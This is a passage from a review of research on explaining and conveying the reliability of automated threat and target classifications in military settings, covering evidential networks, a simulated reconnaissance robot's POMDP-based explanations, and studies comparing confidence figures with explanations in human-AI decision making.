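Bélanger and Martel wrote these templates for users who know nothing of the method. Such users had said they were less interested in how the program obtained a ranking than in why it was the best compromise. Experts in the method get the intermediate figures instead. Bélanger and Martel concede that the novices' version is not completely reliable as an account of the system. This is the separate line of reasoning that Gadbois described, and the example shows its drawback, since a commander who accepts the comparison of 0.54 with 0.46 has no reason to ask about the penalty or about plan 1.

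The approach has not been formally evaluated with its intended users. People without training in the method commented informally that the sentences were much easier to understand than the tables and charts. Bélanger and Martel wanted to improve the text before showing it to officers, because they feared that poor explanations would make officers lose trust in the system. They also saw a use for the text besides persuasion, since users choose the weights and thresholds themselves and an odd-looking explanation may prompt them to change these settings.

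### Measuring what each report contributes

An evidential network links variables such as "radar on" and "hostile intent" and can leave part of the belief uncommitted. If a sensor that is 80 per cent reliable reports that an aircraft's radar is on, the network assigns 0.8 to "on" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted between "on" and "off". Belief in a hypothesis is the total committed to it, and plausibility adds any uncommitted amount that is compatible with it.

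*An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, describes a network that rates an aircraft's threat from 0 to 10 by adding scores for hostile intent (0 to 6) and capability (0 to 4). An active fire-control radar adds two points to intent. Evasive manoeuvres, countermeasures, a political climate of war and evidence that the aircraft is not friendly add one each. Because the model adds intent and capability instead of multiplying them, an aircraft with no hostile intent can score 4. An explanation that followed this rule would expose that questionable feature.

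In *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, Strat and Lowrance (1989) used sensitivity analysis to find out which report mattered. This method measures how the conclusion shifts as the program discounts one piece of evidence. Xu and Smets proved a shortcut in *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning* (2013), a 1990s paper that later appeared online. With one common way of combining evidence, the sensitivity is simply the belief with the report minus the belief without it.

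Take an aircraft that scores 3 for capability and 1 for being non-friendly, in peacetime and without countermeasures. Its threat is 4, plus 2 if its radar is on and 1 if it is manoeuvring evasively. Suppose that one report gives a belief of 0.8 that the radar is on, and another gives 0.9 that the aircraft is manoeuvring (both figures are invented):

| Reports used | Belief that threat is at least 6 | Belief that threat is 7 |
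|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Manoeuvre only | 0 | 0 |
| Radar only | 0.80 | 0 |

If "at least 6" counts as a high threat, the radar report has a sensitivity of 0.80 and the manoeuvre report has a sensitivity of zero, so a template sentence such as "high threat because its fire-control radar is on" would be faithful. If the threshold is 7, the conclusion requires both reports, and each has a sensitivity of 0.72. These sensitivities add up to twice the belief they are supposed to explain, so a sentence that gave each report a share of the credit would be wrong.

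Which evidence a display names as "the most influential" can also depend on how influence is measured. Xu and Smets use the example of a captain who wants to know how many days late a ship will arrive. The weather forecast has the largest effect on the belief that the delay is at most one day (0.266), and the maintenance report has the smallest (0.084). But the forecast also makes that outcome less plausible, so Xu and Smets count it as reducing ignorance and only the maintenance report as real support. When they measure how much information each report adds to the conclusion as a whole, maintenance comes first with 103, against 68 for the forecast.

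*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013), another paper from the 1990s, describes Horizon, a prototype that helps a submarine's sonar team classify ships. Horizon incorporates this information measure, and a text window names the most and least influential pieces of evidence. In Mansell's example, an eyewitness report has the most influence. An operator who doubts the witness can discount or remove the report and have Horizon recalculate the classification.

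An objection to Horizon's evidence can therefore change the classification, whereas the Canadian module would search for a rebuttal. If the label stays the same without the eyewitness's report, the operator has a better reason to accept it. But an operator could also remove inconvenient reports until the label matches a first impression. The naval officers in the earlier simulations tended to stick to their first impressions.

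Neither Mansell nor Benavoli and colleagues report an experiment in which operators accepted or rejected classifications. Mansell ran Horizon on a limited set of synthetic data. Benavoli and colleagues fed their network inputs that were all threatening, all benign or all unknown, and got the ratings they expected. In *Explainability in threat assessment with evidential networks and sensitivity spaces*, Kowalski, Zocholl and Jousselme (2020) applied sensitivity analysis to threat assessments of ships that might tamper with undersea cables. They assessed four vessels and demonstrated the explanations on one. In *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, Hammond (2017) adapted Benavoli and colleagues' software for warship defence and noted that it still needed a graphical interface.

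## A reconnaissance robot that explains its danger warnings

The designers of the naval decision aids left open whether reasons computed from a threat model help people reject wrong classifications. Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested this in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), using a simulated robot that scouts a foreign town. The robot labels each building safe or dangerous, and a human teammate then goes in to search it. Wang and Pynadath worked at the University of Southern California and Hill at the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded the project.

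The robot has a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can spot gunmen, and a microphone that picks up conversations. At each building, the teammate decides only whether to put on protective gear before entering. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team then has to search the whole town again. But the gear takes 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, so using it at every building slows the search.

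In *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2015) designed their simulation so that mistakes had serious consequences, because earlier research had found that people will follow even an incompetent robot when little is at stake. They also kept raw sensor readings and coloured markers for safe and unsafe buildings off the screen, so that participants had to learn about threats from the robot's messages.

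### The robot's model of the town

The robot chooses its labels by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The model has six parts:

- The **states** (S) are the facts that matter, such as the teammate's health and whether a building contains gunmen or chemicals.
- The **actions** (A) are the robot's options, such as moving to the next building or labelling the present one safe.
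- The **transition probabilities** (P) specify how likely each action is to lead to each new state. For example, labelling a contaminated building safe is likely to harm the teammate.
- The **observations** (Ω) are the readings that the sensors can return.
- The **observation probabilities** (O) specify how likely each reading is in each state, for example how often the camera misses gunmen who are present.
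- The **rewards** (R) are numbers that score the states. The robot gains for a fully searched town and a healthy teammate, and loses for time spent.

The robot cannot observe the hidden facts directly, so it stores a probability for each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief. The robot updates this belief after every reading and then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

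The label therefore depends on both the rewards and the evidence. If the designers gave little weight to the teammate's health, the robot would label riskier buildings as safe to finish the search sooner.

### A worked update

Suppose that the robot arrives at a café with a belief of 0.5 that gunmen are inside. Its model puts the camera's miss rate at 30 per cent and its false-alarm rate at 5 per cent (all these figures are invented). The camera detects nobody. That reading has a probability of 0.30 if gunmen are present and 0.95 if they are not, so the new belief is:

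(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.15 ÷ 0.625 = 0.24

The robot labels the café safe and states that it is 76 per cent confident.

Now suppose that the camera is damaged and really misses gunmen 90 per cent of the time. The correct belief would then be:

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.45 ÷ 0.925 = 0.49

The robot should be only about 51 per cent confident, but its model still uses the old miss rate, so it displays 76 per cent. The statement is faithful because it reports the probability that determined the label, but that probability is wrong, and the teammate cannot tell this from the number.

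A second sensor can expose the problem. Suppose the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation in 60 per cent of buildings with gunmen and 30 per cent of those without. If it picks one up in the café, the robot's confidence that the café is safe falls from 76 to 61 per cent. If it picks up a friendly conversation instead, that confidence rises to 85 per cent. The robot would probably label the café safe either way, but the teammate could notice that its confidence is unusually low after the suspicious conversation. If the model had used the camera's true miss rate, the suspicious conversation would have reduced the probability of safety to 35 per cent.

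### A sentence for each part of the model

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, describe templates that turn each part of the model into a sentence. For the café, before any reading from the microphone, they would produce messages like these:

| Part of the model | Message | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
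| Actions | "I think the place is safe." | The action with the highest expected reward |
| States | "I am 76% confident about this assessment." | The belief that the building is safe |
| Transition probabilities | "You have a 24% chance of injury without protective gear." | The chance of injury in each state, weighted by the belief in that state |
| Observations | "My camera has not detected any armed gunmen." | The latest reading |
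| Observation probabilities | "My camera fails to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | The miss rate in the model |
| Rewards | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." | The expected reward for each goal, computed separately |

The injury figure in the example is based on the assumption that gunmen always injure an unprotected visitor. For the rewards, the program checks whether the expected value for each goal is positive or negative and prints the sentence a designer wrote for that case.

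The templates take their content from the same model that produced the label, so they are more faithful than the Canadian template that omitted a penalty when explaining a ranking. But they also repeat any error in the model. One sentence would give the miss rate as 30 per cent even with the damaged camera. It could still be useful as a warning to the teammate that a clear picture proves little. Wang and colleagues did not include this sentence in the messages they tested.

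### Six robots and 160 people

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 140. Only one was on active military service. Each participant worked with one version of the robot on three missions of eight buildings each.

The researchers tested six versions of the robot, combining two levels of ability with three kinds of message. The reliable robot was always right. The faulty robot's camera failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes labelled a dangerous building safe. Its labels were wrong 16.7 per cent of the time. For each robot, one group received only the label. A second group also received a confidence figure, which other researchers have tried with soldiers and pilots. A third received the label with the readings of all three sensors. When participants entered a building, they learned whether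 its label was right.

After each mission, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability and their understanding of its decisions from 1 to 7. The software recorded the share of decisions that matched the robot's label (compliance), the share that were correct (gear in dangerous buildings and no gear in safe ones), and the share of missions completed.

| | Faulty: label only | Faulty: with confidence | Faulty: with readings | Reliable: label only | Reliable: with confidence | Reliable: with readings |
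|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |
| Compliance (%) | 74.2 | 84.6 | 81.5 | 93.4 | 87.8 | 93.0 |
| Correct decisions (%) | 71.9 | 91.9 | 87.0 | 93.4 | 87.8 | 93.0 |
| Missions completed (%) | 52.2 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 94.7 | 91.7 |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except compliance. A person who accepted every label would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. Participants who saw only the label were right 72 per cent of the time, while those who saw either kind of explanation did better than 83 per cent. Participants with explanations therefore outperformed the robot alone, which is half of Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance. The other half, outperforming people who work without the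 robot, was not tested because the experiment had no such group.

The confidence figure and the sensor readings did not differ significantly on any measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants used them in different ways. Participants with the confidence figure could learn to ignore the label when confidence fell below some threshold, such as 75 per cent. Those with the readings could learn to put on the gear whenever the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, even if the camera detected nothing.

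With the reliable robot, explanations made no significant difference on any measure. The table shows the same figures for compliance and correct decisions because this robot was always right, so following it was always correct. Even so, participants overrode it in 7 to 12 per cent of their decisions. The researchers had hoped that explanations would reduce this needless overriding, but found no sign that they did. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), a later analysis of the same experiment, also notes that people with the reliable robot rated it more highly but did not necessarily perform better once its ability was taken into account.

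### The explanation that did not help

*Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) reports a pilot study of an earlier explanation with 121 online participants. This version gave the readings of the chemical detector and the camera but not of a microphone. It also told participants whether to wear the gear and that the gear would slow them down. Among those with the faulty robot, self-rated understanding rose from 4.2 to 5.0. Neither trust nor mission success changed significantly. In Wang and colleagues' fuller analysis, participants with the faulty robot and this explanation completed 43 per cent of their missions, compared with 52 per cent among those who saw only the label.

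The researchers' explanation is convincing. A participant might work out that the camera was broken, but the robot gave the same message for an empty building as for one full of gunmen, so understanding the fault did not help anyone decide which labels to reject. The safe response was to wear the gear everywhere, which took too long.

The microphone provided that trace. But it also provided new evidence about the building, since the robot had used only the other two sensors in the first round. The large improvement therefore does not show that explaining a classification is valuable in itself. Participants given the three readings without any label might have done just as well, because the microphone alone was enough to catch the camera's misses.

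The comparison with the label-only groups also has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited those groups in the first round and the groups with confidence figures or three readings in a second, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 20 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. The second round began with 100 people, so about one in five was missing. If the people who struggled were more likely to quit, the explanations look better than they were.

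Neither weakness is likely to explain the whole effect on mission success with the faulty robot. Even if every missing participant had failed every mission, the groups with explanations would still have completed about two-thirds of their missions or more, compared with 52 per cent with the label alone. The smaller differences in correct decisions are less certain.

### Did trust become better calibrated?

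Participants who saw only the label rated their trust at 6.39 for the robot that never erred and 4.31 for the one that was wrong one time in six. Adding an explanation with confidence figures almost eliminated this difference, with ratings of 6.18 and 6.15. Trust calibration therefore got worse, although participants made much better decisions.

In the pilot paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that explanations should not make the faulty robot seem more trustworthy. When the later versions did so, they argued that participants trusted the robot more because it had become more useful. The questionnaire supports this reading, since it included an item on whether the robot could improve the team's performance. A robot that makes mistakes is more useful if it shows which of its labels are doubtful.

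Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, provide further support from the 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. After the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with correct decisions (0.538) than with compliance (0.275). The people who trusted the robot most had ignored its wrong label and then followed the correct one for the next building, while those who followed both labels trusted it less. People apparently judged the robot by how well they had done with it, and may have been grateful for a warning that helped them override the robot.

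This also means that a high trust rating may result from good decisions rather than cause them. An army would be making a serious mistake if it used such ratings to decide whether the robot could work without a human teammate. The faulty robot received its rating of 6.15 because people were there to catch its errors.

In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) used data from three earlier projects to predict who would follow recommendations. Measures of people's behaviour predicted compliance better than a standard questionnaire on their predisposition to trust did.

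### The same task at a military school

*Is It My Looks?* describes a later experiment in which Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested the confidence figure on 61 students at a US military school, with an average age of 19. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings. Before each mission, the researchers told students they were working with a new robot. Every robot had the broken camera and classified 12 of the 15 buildings correctly. In half of the missions, the robot added its confidence to the label.

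The penalty for entering a dangerous building without protective gear also changed, from restarting the mission to losing three minutes. The gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, and the team had ten minutes for the whole town.

| | Label only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0–1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |
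| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

All five differences were statistically significant. Trust rose by two points while compliance fell by ten, so using either as a measure of the other would have led to the wrong conclusion. In the online study, by contrast, compliance had risen when the faulty robot gave explanations, though not significantly.

The two studies agree better when right and wrong labels are counted separately. Out of every 100 labels the students received, 80 were right and 20 wrong. With the confidence figure, they followed 78.9 labels and decided correctly on 85.1 buildings. Both totals include the right labels they followed, but the first also includes the wrong labels they followed, and the second the wrong labels they ignored. They therefore ignored 6.2 more wrong labels than they followed, which means they ignored 13.1 of the 20 and followed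 6.9. The remaining 72 labels they followed were right, out of a possible 80.

The same calculation for the other groups gives these approximate rates:

| | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, label only | 86% | nearly all |
| Students, with confidence | 90% | 35% |
| Online, faulty robot, label only | 78% | 57% |
| Online, faulty robot, with confidence | 96% | 28% |
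| Online, faulty robot, with readings | 91% | 34% |

The online figures are rougher because participants who died had to search the town again, which changed the number of wrong labels they saw and let them remember where the danger was. But in both studies, people with explanations followed more of the right labels and far fewer of the wrong ones. Explanations that only made people more willing to follow labels would have raised both rates. The figures are not RAIR and RSR, because participants did not record a judgment before seeing the label.

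Wang and colleagues support their claim of better calibration by noting that the students' compliance rate of 78.9 per cent was close to the robot's accuracy of 80 per cent. This is weak evidence, because someone who followed a random 80 per cent of the labels would have a compliance rate equal to the robot's accuracy but be right about only 68 per cent of the buildings.

Students who received the confidence figure felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at naming the parts that needed repair. The figure contains no information about the sensors. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without it had to work out for themselves what was wrong, while those with it relied on the number. Sensor readings would be more useful to a soldier who has to report or fix the robot, although the researchers did not give the online participants a similar test.

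The experiment also varied the robot's appearance and its response to errors. In half of the missions, the robot acknowledged each mistake and promised to update its algorithms later. This had no significant effect on compliance or correct decisions. When the robot gave no confidence figure, the promise raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, with borderline statistical significance. Participants trusted a robot that looked like a dog less than a machine-like one in the first mission, but not in later ones.

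### A confidence figure of 63 per cent

*Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) examined the students' decisions building by building. In the mission it describes in detail, four of the 15 buildings were dangerous. The robot detected the chemical weapons in one of them but missed the gunmen in the other three, so it missed most of the threats despite being 80 per cent accurate overall. Labelling every building safe would have been correct for 11 of the 15, or 73 per cent.

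When the robot missed gunmen, it labelled the building safe with 63 per cent confidence. When a building really was safe, its confidence was 96 or 97 per cent. The 63 per cent figure was a poor estimate of probability, since none of the three buildings that received it was safe. The students could still use it to spot wrong labels, because the robot's confidence was always lower when it wrongly labelled a building safe.

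Given the time penalties, 63 per cent confidence was also too low to label a building safe. Wearing the gear added 40 seconds and an injury added 180, so the gear was worth wearing whenever the risk of danger exceeded 40/180, or about 22 per cent. At 63 per cent confidence the risk was 37 per cent, for an expected loss of 67 seconds without the gear. A robot that minimised the expected loss of time would have labelled all three buildings dangerous. Part of the explanation's benefit was therefore that students could correct for a poorly chosen threshold, which the designers could have corrected themselves. In other settings the operator may know the consequences of an error better than the designer does, and a confidence figure is then more useful than a bare label.

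The students varied widely in how they used the figure. Pynadath and colleagues identified four common patterns:

- Some followed every label and so entered the three buildings with gunmen unprotected.
- Some ignored labels with confidence below about 80 per cent and made no mistakes.
- Some set the threshold at about 90 per cent. They avoided the gunmen but also ignored a correct warning of chemical weapons, which had a confidence of 86 per cent.
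- Some never wore the gear.

The 90 per cent threshold shows how easily a short confidence statement can be misunderstood. If the robot is 86 per cent confident that a building is dangerous, the remaining 14 per cent is no reason to enter unprotected. These students apparently treated the figure as a rating of the whole message, and did the opposite of what the robot advised when the rating was lower. A direct statement of the risk, such as "86% chance of danger", would be harder to misread this way.

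Students made every decision correctly in 108 of about 250 missions with the confidence figure, and in none of about 250 without it. With the figure, 11 students made no mistakes in any of their four missions, while 14 made at least one mistake in every mission, including three who never wore the gear. Pynadath and colleagues think those three lacked motivation, because losing time in the game bothered them less than actually waiting for the gear.

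### Learning from every mistake

The students learned to read the figure by trial and error. Only nine of them made every decision correctly in the first mission, but from the fifth mission on, between 16 and 19 did. They could learn this way because they entered every building and found out at once whether the label had been right. An officer in an air-defence centre may see few real attacks in a career, and an analyst who dismisses an intrusion alert may never learn that it was genuine, so neither would have much chance to learn from experience that a figure of 63 per cent is cause for concern.

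The students also learned to deal with only one fault. The camera always failed in the same way, and the microphone and chemical detector worked perfectly, so each missed gunman produced the same conflict between sensors and the same drop in confidence. In the invented café, a microphone that picked up a friendly conversation despite the gunmen would have raised the robot's confidence in the wrong label to 85 per cent. A teammate who had learned to follow the robot when its confidence was high would then have gone in unprotected. The experiments did not include false alarms, which might require a different rule.

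Wang and colleagues propose fixing this by including the possibility of a broken sensor in the robot's model. The robot could then give the camera less weight each time the teammate found gunmen the camera had missed. In the café, the assumed miss rate would rise from 30 per cent toward 90, and the stated confidence would fall from 76 per cent toward 51, even without conflicting evidence from a microphone. But the robot would need the same prompt feedback as the students, and its stated confidence would still be too high for its first few errors.

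## Reliability information in combat identification and maritime surveillance

The figure of 63 per cent, given without reasons, helped students catch the robot's mistakes. Results like this support telling operators how reliable a classification is instead of explaining in writing why the system made it. An operator with a minute to decide may have no time to weigh an argument but can act on a number. The number may describe the whole system, such as its false-alarm rate in testing, or it may be a confidence score for one label.

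Without reliability information, people may follow worthless advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified simulated enemies and civilian allies and then received random advice from a robot. The advice reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent in both experiments. Participants were more inclined to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, which limited the loss of accuracy. Someone who knew that the advice was random would have had no reason to change an answer.

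### What "unknown" means on a battlefield

Armies use combat identification aids to keep soldiers from shooting their own side. In one design, an interrogator on a soldier's rifle sends a signal, and transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets reply. A reply identifies the target as a friend. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The justification "no reply received" is faithful, but the soldier cannot learn from it how likely the target is to be hostile.

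In an invented example, one transponder in five is broken and no civilians are nearby. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, the aid reports 10 friends and all 50 enemies as unknown, so 83 per cent of the unknown targets are hostile. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, the same equipment, giving the same reason, reports 18 friends and all 10 enemies as unknown, so only 36 per cent of the unknown targets are hostile.

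In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. Twenty-four participants identified simulated targets with and without an aid whose reliability varied, and the researchers told half of them its reliability. They measured reliance by response bias, the tendency to favour one answer, such as "enemy", regardless of what the target looks like. A soldier should lean toward "enemy" if 83 per cent of unknown targets are hostile, but should demand much better visual evidence before choosing "enemy" if only 36 per cent are. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who did not.

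Knowing about a fault does not always help people work around it. In another infantry simulation, a display of friendly soldiers' positions became far less effective when its updates arrived ten seconds late, whether or not participants knew about the delay. Participants who knew could distrust the displayed positions, but they still did not know where the soldiers were.

Other aids only point out where people are. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave 28 soldiers an aid that was more likely to detect one kind of target than another. If an aid detects enemies more often than friends, a highlight is some evidence that the target is an enemy. In an email quoted in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands wrote that participants who knew of such a bias were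 more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. Using the bias as evidence is sensible only if the bias is the same on the battlefield as in testing.

### Telling mine hunters the false-alarm rate

Navies search for mines by examining sonar images of the seabed, and a target recognition program can mark suspicious objects for the operator. Designers usually set these programs to mark too much rather than too little, because a missed mine can sink a ship. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, tested the effect of telling people about this setting. Seventy participants from a Canadian university looked for mines with and without a program that drew a rectangle around anything it classified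 as a mine.

The program had two settings, both right on 83 of every 100 images, half of which contained a mine. The settings differed only in the kind of error:

| Per 100 images | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 | 45 |
| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Rectangles that contain a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that contain a mine | 20% | 12% |

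An operator deciding about a particular image needs the last two rows, which follow from the others. The researchers instead told half of the participants the false-alarm rate, 12 or 24 per cent. They described it as a share of all trials, when it was a share of the images without mines, and so overstated the number of false alarms by a factor of two. The printed script also describes the high setting as detecting fewer mines, when it detected more. This may be a misprint.

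Participants who knew the rate trusted the program more at both settings, even though it did not improve accuracy. The two groups together were right on 84 per cent of images in their second round without the program, 81 per cent with the low setting and 82 per cent with the high one. The response bias of participants who knew the rate also stayed nearly constant, while the others reported more mines when the program reported more. But knowing the rate did not make participants better at telling mines from other objects.

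The two disclosure experiments also show that a change in response bias should be interpreted in light of the automation's reliability. In the combat identification task, informed participants did well because their bias changed with the aid's reliability. In the mine task, the program's overall accuracy never changed, and informed participants kept their bias steady.

A false-alarm rate is also harder to use at sea than in the laboratory. If only 10 of every 1,000 images contained a mine, the high setting would mark nine of the mines and about 238 harmless objects. Fewer than 4 per cent of its rectangles would contain a mine, compared with 79 per cent in the experiment, even though the program and its false-alarm rate would be the same.

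### Showing pilots and soldiers the uncertainty

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale*, interviewed people who operate threat-evaluation systems about displays that would show the system's uncertainty and reasoning. Some of these researchers then tested such a display on fighter pilots, who had to classify objects. One version gave only text about the object. A second added the system's suggested class. A third also graphed the sensor values behind the suggestion and past values with their uncertainty.

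The pilots classified the most objects correctly with the third version and trusted it most. They took longer with the two versions that made a suggestion than with text alone. Their workload was slightly higher with the third version, and their confidence in their own decisions did not differ between versions. They expected that such an aid would help them decide faster and more confidently after longer training.

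The pilots' results do not show whether uncertainty matters more than reasons, because the third version added both uncertainty and sensor values, which are a kind of justification. A pilot could have caught a wrong suggestion from the sensor values alone. The results are still a reason not to leave out the evidence to save time, since pilots took longer with the third version but also classified better.

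*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence ministry's research organisation, found similar difficulties in separating the effects of reasoning and uncertainty information. It examined experiments on systems that disclose different amounts about themselves. Information about a system's reasoning generally improved performance, although in some experiments more information made it worse. In one experiment, trust rose only when the system also disclosed its uncertainty. In another, trust rose when the system gave its reasoning, and adding uncertainty had no further effect. Usability ratings also conflicted. The experiments that tested uncertainty added it to a display that already gave reasons, so they do not show how operators would have responded to uncertainty alone.

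Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) came closer to testing this in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. They gave soldiers a threat estimate with no reasons. In virtual reality, a uniformed figure walked toward the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to judge from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. A box surrounded the figure, and in two of the three conditions a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the system's estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. An estimate of 75 per cent filled three-quarters of the bar or eight of the dots. The estimate became more accurate as the figure approached. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the analysis covers 29.

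Neither display clearly changed the total number of errors, but both seem to have changed the kind of error. With only the box, the soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy. For clearly camouflaged figures that started far away, 18 per cent of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38 per cent of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, 33 per cent of "enemy" answers and 37 per cent of "friendly" answers were wrong.

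Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the estimate more when the target is hard to see. That is plausible, but the extra trust doesn't appear to have helped. A larger share of the "enemy" answers was wrong, while the "friendly" answers were hardly more reliable, so the estimate may have weakened a habit that protects soldiers from friendly fire. The margins of error are wide, so the increase from 18 to 33 per cent could be due to chance. The soldiers also answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when the estimate may still have been poor.

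### Confidence and explanation side by side

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested confidence information and explanations separately in a civilian task. Participants recruited online were given eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own answer and a program's. Some had to choose without seeing the program's prediction. The program was right in 75 per cent of the 40 test cases and the participants in 65 per cent.

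Seventy-two people took part in the first experiment. Half saw how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people. Those who saw this figure switched to the program much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, whereas the others switched about equally often whether it was nearly certain or close to chance. Seeing the figure therefore made participants' trust better calibrated, even among those who could not see the program's prediction.

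However, their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases were hard for both the program and the participants. The participants were less accurate than the program at every level of confidence, so when they saw a low score, they had reason to doubt the program's answer but no better answer to replace it with.

An example with invented figures supports this explanation. Suppose that the program is right on 55 of 100 difficult cases, a participant is right on 52, and they disagree on 45. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the program is right in 24 of the disagreements and the participant in 21. Even when the program's confidence is only 55 per cent, the participant does better by always switching to its answer, unless something else about the case indicates who is right. The robot's teammates had such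 an indication, because a low score appeared whenever the microphone and camera data conflicted.

The second experiment replaced the confidence figure with a feature-attribution explanation, in which bars of two colours showed how far each of the eight facts had pushed the prediction up or down. The two colours nearly balance when the program is unsure, so the bars can in principle also reveal uncertainty, but participants did not use them this way. They switched about equally often at every level of the program's confidence, as did people given no extra information, and their accuracy did not improve.

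The result favours confidence over explanation for calibrating trust, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only nine people. The explanations were charts, not sentences, and participants had to add up eight bars to estimate what the confidence figure showed directly. A written justification could combine the reason with a warning, as in "marital status and working hours point in opposite directions, so this prediction is doubtful". Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

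They also explain why some earlier research had made explanations look better. In one experiment on detecting deception, the program was right 87 per cent of the time and people only 51 per cent. Explanations made participants accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. With a gap that large, almost anything that made people agree with the program more often would improve their accuracy.

### Attempts to follow up the comparison

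Two publications from 2025 are relevant to the same question, although neither repeats the comparison. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, by Meyers, Murry and colleagues, examined how people perceive classifiers with calibrated or uncalibrated confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, labels given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. The team, which included members of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, analysed written comments from 130 online participants.

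Each participant checked a classifier's labels for pictures of cats and dogs in sets of 15, with 15 seconds for each set. On average, three labels in each set were wrong. A green border meant the classifier's confidence was at least 80 per cent, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Participants started with a bonus of $10 and lost 25 cents for each error left at the end.

Half the participants worked with an ordinary classifier, which was highly confident even when it was wrong. The others worked with a calibrated one, and they mentioned far more often that the classifier was accurate when it was confident. One wrote that green labels were right about 95 per cent of the time and yellow labels wrong about 95 per cent of the time. This is a usable rule, and in a task with two possible answers, yellow labels that are nearly always wrong would also be valuable, because the user could reverse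 them.

Meyers and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by overlapping teams. People with a calibrated classifier performed better, decided faster and were more willing to rely on it, but they reported a better understanding of how it worked only in a task where they could see what its doubtful cases had in common. The robot's confidence figure likewise improved the students' decisions but did not help them diagnose its faults.

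Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, gave 96 people only accuracy percentages for programs that recognise handwritten digits. Another 100 also saw example images and a map of all the images, which marked those whose classification was uncertain. Participants rated how trustworthy the programs were and did not use them to classify anything, so the study can show whether people prefer the better program but not whether they reject its wrong labels. In one pair, the first program scored 99 per cent on one measure but only 80 per cent on validation images, and the second scored 95 and 90, so a person who saw only the first measure would choose the worse program.

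### Confident labels for unfamiliar objects

Confidence scores are least reliable when a classifier is given something unlike its training data, because the usual method of calculating them divides 100 per cent among only the classes it was trained on. Suppose a classifier trained only on fishing boats and patrol boats gives a vessel raw scores of 4 for "fishing boat" and 1 for "patrol boat". The usual conversion, e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹), gives 95 per cent for "fishing boat". If the vessel is an unmanned attack craft, both classes are wrong, but the classifier cannot assign a share to "neither". The 95 per cent means only that the vessel looks more like a fishing boat than a patrol boat.

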